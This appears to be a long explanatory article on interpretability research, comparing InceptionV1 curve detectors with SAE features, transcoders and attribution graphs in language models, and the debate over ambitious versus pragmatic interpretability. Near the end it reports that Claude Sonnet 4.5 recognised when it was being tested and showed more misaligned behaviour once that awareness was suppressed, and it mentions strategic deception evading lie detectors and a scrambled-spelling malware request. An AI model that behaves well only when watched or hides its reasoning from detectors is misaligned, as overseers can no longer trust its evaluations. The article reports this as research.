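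The InceptionV1 researchers relied more on agreement between these tests than on any single test. For example, many of the photographs that most activate neuron 3b:379, a curve detector, show clocks, so photographs alone could suggest that it detects clocks. Optimized images and drawn curves rule that out.

### A feature for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues' most thorough case was a feature that responds to text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. To check it on millions of tokens, they needed a way to recognize such text without the SAE. Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so they could score any string $s$ by

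$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

which is positive when the string is more likely in Arabic text than in the data as a whole.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fired, about 620 times its normal share. The proportion rose with the strength of the firing, from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% at strengths above 5. To judge how much the weak cases matter, Bricken and colleagues weighted each firing by its strength, a measure they borrowed from the curve detector study. In that study, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 3b:379's total activation, although clear curves are so rare in photographs that they barely show up in a plain count. Most of the Arabic feature's total activation likewise came from Arabic text.

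In five randomly chosen examples, the feature did not fire on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Over 40 million tokens, the first feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the Arabic-script score.

The researchers next tested how the feature affects the model. When they subtracted it from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens and better at predicting a full stop, which other scripts also use. They then gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which would normally be followed by more numbers, and held the feature at its highest observed value. The output changed in line with the Arabic-script label. Since the SAE was not trained on the model's outputs, these results show that the feature affects what the model does and is more than a pattern in the text.

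Bricken and colleagues also had to show that the feature was not simply one of the model's neurons, a question that did not arise for curve detectors because they were themselves neurons. They looked at the 20 texts that activated each neuron most strongly. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its texts, in a single example, and 18 of its other examples were in English. At least 27 neurons had sizeable coefficients in the feature's direction, and the three largest coefficients were negative. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and found a feature in it whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original feature.

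This evidence about the feature's effects is at least as good as what the InceptionV1 researchers had for curves. It leaves a gap on implementation, since it doesn't explain how the transformer computes that a text is in Arabic script. The example is also an easy one, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. They chose features for which a simple formula could stand in for the label, and they say this would be difficult for something like text about fantasy games. Even for the chosen features, the formula sometimes fits badly. The correlation for the base64 feature was only 0.38, mostly because the formula also counted hexadecimal strings, for which the SAE had a separate feature.

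### Why feature visualization did not suit text

To make a feature visualization, researchers start with random noise and compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation. They adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat this many times. The results tend to look noisy, so researchers also add constraints that favour more natural images. Because the image is optimized to make the neuron fire, Olah and colleagues treated it as evidence of what causes the firing, whereas a photograph that activates the neuron may also contain things that merely accompany the cause.

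Feature visualization needs an input that can change by small amounts, but tokens come from a fixed list, so "cat" can't be moved slightly toward "dog". Researchers can optimize the embedding vector instead, but the best vector usually doesn't match any token, and the effect may disappear when they replace it with the nearest real one. Trying every prompt is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10<sup>47</sup> prompts of ten tokens.

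Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar got around part of the problem in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (2024). They used gradients only to propose promising token swaps, then tested them and kept prompts that both activated the chosen neuron and read fluently. The method works, but it never became the routine first step that feature visualization was for InceptionV1.

Instead, researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and often have a language model write the label. They test the feature's causal role by steering, which means setting the feature to a chosen value while the model runs, as in the Arabic example. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

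Steering shows what happens after a feature fires, so it doesn't replace feature visualization, which used optimized images to show what makes a neuron fire. To learn what makes a feature fire in a language model, researchers mostly rely on natural text, which contains accidental associations, and on editing text by hand.

The obstacle to feature visualization is the input, not the transformer. The method still works on vision transformers because they take in pixels. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used it on DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. As they moved their optimization target through a region of the model's activations, the optimized pictures changed smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower.

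### Do the pictures help people understand?

Critics of the vision work had doubts about feature visualization even for vision models. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) objected that attractive pictures make people feel they understand, whether or not the pictures are accurate. They argued that visualizing a neuron encourages people to assume, often without checking, that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of what the network does, and that the neuron is typical of the network.

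The example for the first assumption, from Ferenc Huszár, is a neuron that responds to images of random noise. An optimization method may produce a plain grey square as the ideal input, though the images that excite the neuron look like television static.

For the second assumption, they cite experiments on class selectivity, which is how much a neuron's response differs between categories such as dog breeds. In one, they trained networks with a penalty on class-selective neurons and found that the networks did not need them and that some performed better without them. This is weaker evidence against curve detectors than it looks, because curves can occur in almost any category, so a neuron could detect them perfectly and still have little class selectivity.

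Leavitt and Morcos also sketched an example of a strong hypothesis, using curves. If single neurons matter, removing the curve-selective ones should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If combinations of neurons matter more, removing a curve direction not aligned with any neuron should reduce accuracy more. Bricken and colleagues later ran similar tests by removing SAE features from a language model.

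Two studies from Tübingen measured whether feature visualizations help people predict what a unit will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images for units in InceptionV1, either feature visualizations or the natural photographs that activated the unit most. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the unit strongly. They were right 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% of the time with photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

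When participants saw only one reference image, the figures fell to 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that Olah and colleagues had picked as particularly interpretable did not produce significantly better results than random ones. The samples were small, with 10 participants in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

This was perhaps an unfair test of feature visualization, because example photographs naturally resemble the photographs that people have to judge. The special advantage of feature visualization was supposed to be that it isolates causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that directly with 323 crowdworkers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. Participants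 had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Those who knew what caused the unit to fire should have been able to tell which patch covered it.

Without any reference images, participants got 60% right, which is above chance. With feature visualizations they got about 67%, and with photographs or a mixture of the two they got 66% to 67%. The visualizations helped, but they had no measurable advantage over photographs at the one task where they were supposed to be better. Both studies used only images at the extremes of a unit's activation, so they don't show how well people understand its behaviour in between.

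In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks whose feature visualizations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks process ordinary photographs. They designed these networks to mislead, but they also found that ordinary networks process feature visualizations very differently from natural images.

None of this much weakens the case for curve detectors, which also rests on photographs, drawn curves and weights. The InceptionV1 researchers also hand-labelled more than 800 images from across one neuron's whole range of activation. It matters more for neurons that people labelled after a glance at a picture, including most of the 3,000 that Olah's group considered well understood. The human studies are mildly reassuring for language models, because the method that can't be used on text was no better than the one that can.

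### Labels on SAE features

Some of these objections also apply to SAE features. The most important is that extreme examples can mislead, as they did in the tests of SoLU neurons. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them for their blind comparison of features and neurons. Stronger activations fitted the labels better than weaker ones, which may mean that some learned directions are slightly wrong.

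They also ran what was in effect a larger version of the Tübingen experiment, with Claude in place of the participants, using an approach from an earlier study by Bills and colleagues. Claude read texts on which a feature fired, wrote an explanation, and then used only that explanation to predict the feature's strength on 540 tokens. Its predictions were considerably better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude had to judge from the explanation whether a feature would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. That leaves a lot unexplained, although some of the errors may come from Claude's reading of the explanation.

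Ablation and steering can test Leavitt and Morcos's second assumption, that a unit does a distinct job. But steering has a problem similar to that of optimized images. A feature set to ten times its maximum activation is far outside the range of normal use, and its effect there may differ from its effect at ordinary strength.

Their remaining worry, about the lack of falsifiable claims, already had a partial answer when they published. In March 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that some researchers wanted to judge interpretability by benchmarks and others by user studies, but that they themselves preferred to study networks as biologists study organisms and make falsifiable claims about them. They argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when the weights change. They accepted that the work was qualitative,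 and noted that the discovery of cells had been too.

Olah and Adam Jermyn came back to this in Anthropic's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argue that qualitative observations can be strong evidence when they contain structure that the method of observation could not have produced. The curve-shaped weights in InceptionV1 seem a fair example, since they are unlikely to be an accident of how the researchers drew the diagrams.

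The argument depends on knowing what the method would produce regardless of what the network has learned, and this is easy to get wrong. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a network's weights with random ones and found that several saliency methods still gave nearly the same maps. The maps looked sensible because they traced the edges of objects, and people find edges meaningful.

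Bricken and colleagues ran the equivalent check on SAEs. They shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on its activations. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The others fired on arbitrary-looking parts of things like computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. So the SAE does not produce interpretable features from just any network. The researchers judged the features by eye, but they published them for others to inspect.

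### Features with more than one dimension

A label can be accurate for one feature and still miss what the network represents. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes one SAE feature labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another that concerns extreme heat. Both labels are right, but the activations behind them form a single curved shape along which temperature varies continuously, and each feature covers one stretch of it.

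A simple example shows why an SAE splits curve orientation into several features. Suppose a network represents the orientation $\theta$ of a curve as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so that all orientations together form a circle. Two coordinates describe the circle exactly, but SAE feature activations cannot be negative, so covering it takes at least three features. With four, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the SAE reconstructs a curve at 45 degrees by activating two neighboring features at 0.71 each. The penalty depends on the total activation, which is 1.41 for this curve but 1 for a curve at exactly 0 degrees, so adding a feature at 45 degrees would lower the penalty.

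Additional features make the worst case cheaper. With $n$ evenly spaced features, it costs

$$\frac{1}{\cos(180^\circ/n)}$$

which is 1.41 for four features, 1.08 for eight and 1.02 for sixteen. The cost continues to fall however many features the SAE has, so a large enough dictionary will go on cutting the circle into smaller pieces. Bricken and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2023, when they suggested that curved "feature manifolds" might explain why features continued to split. On activations from real networks, Goodfire found something between the extremes, with a moderate number of features that each cover a region and partly overlap.

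Fel and colleagues changed the unit. Their block-sparse featurizer is similar to an SAE, but its directions come in groups, called blocks, and it limits the number of active blocks instead of the number of active directions:

$$\hat x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

Here $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ is a short list of coordinates within the block, and $S$ is the small set of active blocks. In two of the three versions, these are the blocks with the longest $z_g$. The length of $z_g$ indicates how strongly the concept is present, and its position within the block indicates which variant of the concept it is. A feature in this sense returns several numbers, so it is no longer a scalar function of the input.

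The first test used artificial activations made from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The block methods recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance on average, and an ordinary SAE about 53%. On DINOv3, block codes also described the activations in fewer bits. Part of the saving comes from specifying which units are active, which takes about 78 bits for 10 of 1,000 three-dimensional blocks and about 239 bits for 30 of 3,000 separate features.

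In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun allowed each block 16 dimensions, but the blocks used only two to four on average. They suggest this is unsurprising for images, which are flat projections of a three-dimensional world. If they are right, the number may well be different for text.

Fel and colleagues also returned to the curve detectors. A single block in InceptionV1 stayed active for curves of every orientation, while each neuron and each SAE feature covered only a narrow range. As a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's activations traced a closed loop. They split this loop into parts that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn. The first three parts made up 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which they argue explains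 the earlier observation that some curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 respond equally to both. Any pattern that repeats with rotation can be written as a sum of such parts, so finding them proves little by itself. The evidence is that a few parts account for nearly all of the variance, far from what they found in a random baseline.

The Distill group had already come close to this picture. Olah and colleagues thanked the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for stressing to them in 2019 that families of neurons are important, and their glossary defines a family as features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. Their fourth argument, joint tuning, shows that the detectors together cover a full circle of orientations, with each one's response fading as its neighbour's grows. But they did not treat the circle as the unit, since they drew their circuits between single neurons.

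Curved features also make something like joint tuning possible in language models. If a model represents temperature as a continuous shape, researchers can vary the temperature in a sentence and watch the activation move along the shape, much as the InceptionV1 researchers rotated photographs. Goodfire has found such shapes in Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 8B by grouping SAE features that tend to fire in related patterns. Fel and colleagues tested their block method only on image models, and Fel, Kowal and Byun do not expect it to suit every kind of network.

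## Is a circuit in a language model the same kind of thing as a circuit in InceptionV1?

The curve circuit in InceptionV1 is part of the network, and its weights are the same for every image, so researchers could describe it without mentioning any particular one. Language model researchers have used "circuit" for other things. At first they usually meant a group of attention heads and MLP layers that matter for one task. Since 2025 they have often meant a map of which features influenced which others on a single prompt.

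### Circuits made of attention heads

Single neurons in language models were hard to understand, so many researchers used whole attention heads and MLP layers as their units. To find which heads and layers mattered for a task, they ran the model on two prompts that differed in one respect and copied activations from one run into the other.

The standard example is a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. If the second half begins with "Mary gave" instead, the right answer is "John". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model scores "Mary" 3 points above "John" on the first prompt and 3 points below on the second. A researcher reruns the first prompt but replaces one attention head's output with its output from the second prompt. If the lead of "Mary" falls from 3 to 1, that head accounts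 for 2 of the 6 points that separate the two runs. If the lead stays at 3, the head probably does little to distinguish the prompts. Replacing only what one head receives from another shows how heads are connected.

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues used experiments of this kind to identify a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that one name occurs twice, others use this to turn attention away from that name, and a third group attends to the remaining name and copies it. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the circuit contains over two dozen heads, each with 64 channels, and that Wang and colleagues didn't try to explain the MLP layers.

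Like the dog-head circuit, this is an algorithm with intermediate steps, and researchers tested their account of each by interfering with a step. But the nodes are different. The InceptionV1 researchers could say what a curve detector responds to before they knew anything about the circuits it belongs to. A head that copies the remaining name may do something else in other texts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) say they want smaller units because large components play many unrelated roles.

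The connections are different too, because they are measured effects rather than weights. Heads with different weights can have the same effect, as with the two kinds of induction head. The measured effects also depend on which prompts the researcher compares. Both sentences above call for a name, so swapping activations between them can't reveal which parts of the model determine that a name should come next.

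### Replacing the MLP layers

Ameisen and colleagues returned to using features as the nodes of a circuit. Sparse autoencoders already provided features, but there were too many neurons to trace between one feature and the next. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the computation of the MLP layer. Each of its features reads one direction of the residual stream and writes its contribution to the layer's output, so researchers can trace connections between features without going through the neurons.

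Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the imitation $\hat y^\ell$ of the MLP layer's output are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

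A JumpReLU returns its input if the input exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. Training minimizes the error in $\hat y^\ell$ plus a penalty on active features.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers because models often repeat the same computation across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. In two graphs of the same prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones. The shorter chain is easier to read, but it may not be what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues mention that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the longer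 version, which the shorter one cannot show.

Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLP layers with these features and call the result the replacement model. They trained versions for a small 18-layer transformer, with up to 10 million features, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, with up to 30 million. They tested only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy cases. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of these test prompts.

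A substitute that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining any one answer, so they make a corrected copy for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, the rescaling factors of its normalization steps, and the difference between each MLP layer's true output and the transcoder's imitation. They then hold all of these fixed in the copy. The recorded differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed into later features but have no inputs and no interpretation. With these corrections, the copy gives exactly the original's output. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

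### One edge, with numbers

Once the attention patterns and rescaling factors are fixed, everything between two features is linear. The strength of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a weight, and the target's total input $h_t$ is the sum of its edges:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Take an invented example in which the target is a feature that makes the model say "Austin" and has a threshold of 3. A Texas feature is active with strength 4 and has a weight of 0.5 to the target. A feature for saying the name of a capital is active with strength 3 and has a weight of 0.8. The error nodes contribute −0.4. The target's input is then

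$$4 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 0.8 - 0.4 = 2 + 2.4 - 0.4 = 4$$

The target's input is above the threshold, so the target fires, and the graph contains an edge of strength 2 from Texas to "say Austin". If the prompt is about Oakland instead, the Texas feature is inactive and its edge is 0 × 0.5 = 0. The target's input falls to 2, which is below the threshold, so both the edge and the target disappear from the graph. Someone who looked only at the Oakland graph would not learn that the connection exists.

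The weight can change as well. If the Texas feature fires on an earlier token, its signal reaches the last token only through attention heads. Suppose the weight would be 1 if a head gave that token all of its attention, but the head gives it half, so the weight is 0.5. In a longer text where the head gives it only a tenth, the weight is 0.1 and the edge shrinks from 2 to 0.4. Between features on the same token, part of the weight is direct and doesn't depend on the prompt. In InceptionV1, none of the weights depend on the input, including those between different positions.

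An attribution graph is therefore like a log of one run of a program, whereas the diagrams of the curve circuit are like part of the program itself. To learn what the model does on other inputs, researchers have to collect more graphs or find the fixed weights behind them.

### Cutting the graph down

About a hundred features are active on each token, and a short prompt can have millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges, scale each node's inputs so that they add up to 1, and then add up the influence along every path to the output. If $A$ is the table of scaled edges, the total is

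$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

For example, suppose Dallas features provide 80% of the input to Texas features, and Texas features provide 50% of the input to the output "Austin". If Dallas features also provide 10% of the input to "Austin" directly, their total influence on it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5.

Removing the least influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can still remain, so researchers group similar features by hand into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. The InceptionV1 researchers also grouped neurons into families, but the members of a family were variations on one theme, such as curves in ten orientations. Features in a supernode may share only a property that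 matters for one prompt. On a prompt about an acronym, for instance, three features for "Digital" belong together because the word starts with D.

### From Dallas to Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It starts with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin" 98% of the time. The model might identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorized that Dallas and Austin go together in sentences like this.

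They sorted the important features into groups:

- **Capital:** some of these fire on the exact word "capital", and others on words for it in several languages.
- **Texas:** these cover various matters to do with the state, such as its laws and government, but neither Dallas nor Austin in particular.
- **Say a capital:** these raise the scores of many capital cities. One does so mainly for countries, but fires most strongly on lists of US states with their capitals.
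- **Say Austin:** one of these fires on landmarks in central Texas, but they put it here because it strongly promotes the word "Austin".

In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some help from features for "state". Separately, the features for "capital" activate those for saying a capital. The Texas and say-a-capital features then both raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through the say-Austin features. A direct edge also runs from the Dallas features to the say-Austin features, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut. The dog-head circuit has similar shortcuts.

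These findings describe the corrected copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on the original model by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its usual strength. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the say-a-capital features almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the say-a-capital features made the model continue with something other than a capital.

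They then exchanged the middle step. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features that they had found with the prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". In the results that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives for five such exchanges, the new answer always came out on top:

| Features put in place of Texas | Strength | Answer | Probability |
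|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is good evidence that the model represents the state in a separate step, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento when someone edits only that step. It is less clear how closely the graph describes the details of that step. The three places that aren't US states needed much stronger signals, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these places fit the circuit less naturally. Steering this strongly also takes the model outside its normal range.

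Their technique holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer are bound to respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual answers. They also fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust either one to fit the results. But nobody built a replacement for the Texas step by hand and checked that it worked, as the InceptionV1 project did for curve detectors.

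### A circuit that researchers could check on every input

The InceptionV1 researchers tested curve detectors on drawings that covered every radius and orientation. Researchers can rarely test language model features on every relevant input, but they can for the addition of two numbers below 100, because there are only 10,000 such sums. Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activation on all of them.

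On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several paths in parallel. One uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Others estimate the size of the sum, with features for something near 92. Combined, these paths give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit but kept the tens digit of 95. Suppressing the 9 in the same way gave 91, though the same logic predicts 92, and the researchers warn against reading much into such numbers.

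The graph also contains features that fire only for particular pairs of last digits, such as 6 and 9. A short argument explains why the model needs them. The input to a feature is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and one that depends on the second, so for any four numbers

$$h(x, y) + h(z, w) = h(x, w) + h(z, y)$$

If a feature adds a contribution from each of two numbers and fires when the total exceeds a threshold, it can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. A feature that fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the same four contributions make up both pairs of totals. Detecting the sum therefore requires an intermediate layer of features for particular pairs. This explanation derives the circuit's shape from what its units can compute, similar to the account of tangents in the curve circuit.

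The complete plots also exposed mistakes. From text examples alone, Ameisen and colleagues had thought that a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was a feature for sums that end in 5. They ask how much worse such errors must be for features in vaguer areas, such as the many shades of refusal, where no complete set of inputs exists.

### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and they write that even in those cases their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

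Error nodes cause some of the failures. In one attempt to trick the model, a user asks for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refuses. Almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, presumably because the transcoder had seen little text like them, so the graph doesn't show where the refusal came from.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity determines the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features are inactive, but those features don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. A researcher reading weights in InceptionV1 doesn't have this problem, because an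 inhibitory weight is visible whether or not it suppresses anything on a particular image.

Findings from one prompt are also hard to apply to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became more specific as the transcoder grew. The graphs for two prompts may therefore have no node in common at a step that looks the same to a person.

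They also measured how well the corrected copy predicts the original model's response when someone disturbs a feature. One layer later, the changes in the two models point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grow with each later layer. Influence in the graph is still a useful guide to which features affect which others, since its rank correlation with the measured effects of removing features was 0.72.

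### A test on a circuit that others had already worked out

Goodfire tried the method on a behavior that researchers had already explained, so it could compare the results. Given a prompt like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to complete it with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced this mostly to certain MLP neurons, which lower the scores of two-digit numbers below the starting year's last two digits and raise the scores of those above.

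Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder had 589,824 features, and its replacement model matched GPT-2's next token 59% of the time, in line with Anthropic's results. Goodfire took the features from the 1711 prompt's graph that most affected the ten most likely outputs. It then ran about a hundred versions of the prompt, one for each starting year, and plotted how much each feature promoted each possible completion.

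They found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, but the results were less clean. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" promotes large numbers, especially above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it can promote 62 after 1790. Another matters only if the starting year is 11. A third promotes small numbers, which is wrong for this task. Surprisingly, one feature promotes even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it fires before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons".

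Part of the mess may come from Goodfire's procedure. Goodfire chose features on a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues had combined statistics from many, and did not group similar features. The measure Goodfire borrowed for a feature's effect was also designed for the transformer's own components. Still, the neuron account was tidier than the feature account, which is awkward because features are meant to be more interpretable than neurons. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits also suggest that neurons can provide a tidy account.

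### Attention

Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, its graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why. For some prompts, the why is what needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model looked there because "Aunt" came just before it. The 2021 account of induction heads explained this, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might count as a regression here. Similarly, when the model has to choose among three dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that it answered "B" because of a feature on option B, but not how it recognized 1945 as correct.

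To explain attention, researchers need to know its units, and a single head may be as unreliable a unit as a single neuron. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for attention superposition, in which the model spreads one attention behaviour over several heads. They trained transcoders for attention layers whose features could each use a mixture of the heads' attention patterns, and compared them with versions that limited each feature to one head. At the same accuracy, the one-head versions usually needed two to four times as many active features, and their features more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens.

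Behaviours may also spread over layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on two attention layers together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on the layers separately, with the same accuracy. Jermyn and colleagues describe these 2025 results as preliminary. If they hold up, the indirect-object circuit has a problem besides its size, because its nodes are whole attention heads and the real units may be parts of several heads.

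None of this explains why a head attends where it does. The score for attending from one token to another depends on both tokens at once, so researchers can split it into contributions from pairs of features:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{q}\sum_{k} a_q\, a_k\, w_{qk}$$

Here $q$ runs over the features active on the current token and $k$ over those on the earlier token. For "Aunt Sally", a large term would pair a feature for "Aunt" on the current token with one for "the previous word was Aunt" on "Sally". With a hundred features active on each token, there are 10,000 pairs for each head and each pair of tokens. Anthropic's team extended its attribution graphs in this direction later in 2025. Jermyn and colleagues had also started on another approach, training matched pairs of features so that each feature on one side interacts with only one on the other.

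### Is complete reverse engineering still the aim?

The Distill group wanted to understand all of InceptionV1. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped for something similar in language models. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda on a podcast in July 2025, summed up Nanda's new view as a warning that the most ambitious version of that goal is "probably dead".

Nanda's team explained its change of course that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team lists several obstacles to near-complete reverse engineering, including superposition across layers, the persistent approximation error of learned dictionaries, and models' tendency to compensate for damage. Models also now work through long chains of reasoning and use tools, so a single prediction is a smaller part of what they do. The team wants researchers to pick a concrete problem related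 to the safety of advanced AI, try simple methods first and measure whether they help, though it doesn't regard ambitious work as useless.

Their example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% on Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour but had become good at noticing that it was being tested. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. The method was useful even though the researchers understood very little of what was going on inside the model.

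Gao replies that a fix nobody understands can stop working without warning. He compares relying on such fixes to changing settings in broken software until the fault disappears, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger. As evidence of progress, he cites OpenAI's work on models with sparse weights, in which circuits of half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours about as complex as the indirect-object task. But OpenAI trained those models from scratch to be readable, and Gao admits that neurons chosen at random from them are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. He also counts attribution graphs as ambitious work that gives up some rigour so that it can be applied to the largest models.

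In the comments on the two essays, one person told Gao that full understanding is unattainable because models absorb more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The InceptionV1 project had already met a mild form of this problem with the curve detectors. Another commenter defended ambitious work, arguing that developers who use a partial signal to correct a model also push it to hide whatever the signal detects, and that an understanding of causes might be harder to evade.

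Another objection to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* was that important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Someone else replied that the great majority of progress comes in small steps. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* raises a more specific worry. Complete understanding might one day guarantee that an AI reports its beliefs honestly, and it isn't obvious what comparable guarantee pragmatic work could offer. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes judging interpretability tools by how they do on a chosen measure. Nanda's team accepts part of this criticism, noting that a lie detector catching only explicit admissions would do very well on a test but miss strategic deception.

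Nanda's team and Gao agree more on practice than on aims. Nanda's team calls ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several, and Gao agrees that research needs measurable feedback. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both essays, argues that each is partly right. Nanda's team would judge all interpretability by its results on practical tasks, while Gao would judge it by how much of a model's behaviour is preserved when an explanation replaces the real computation. He reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind. He takes that as a reason to work through weaker tests first, though it is also consistent with the goal being far out of reach.

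## Can weights be read directly after all?

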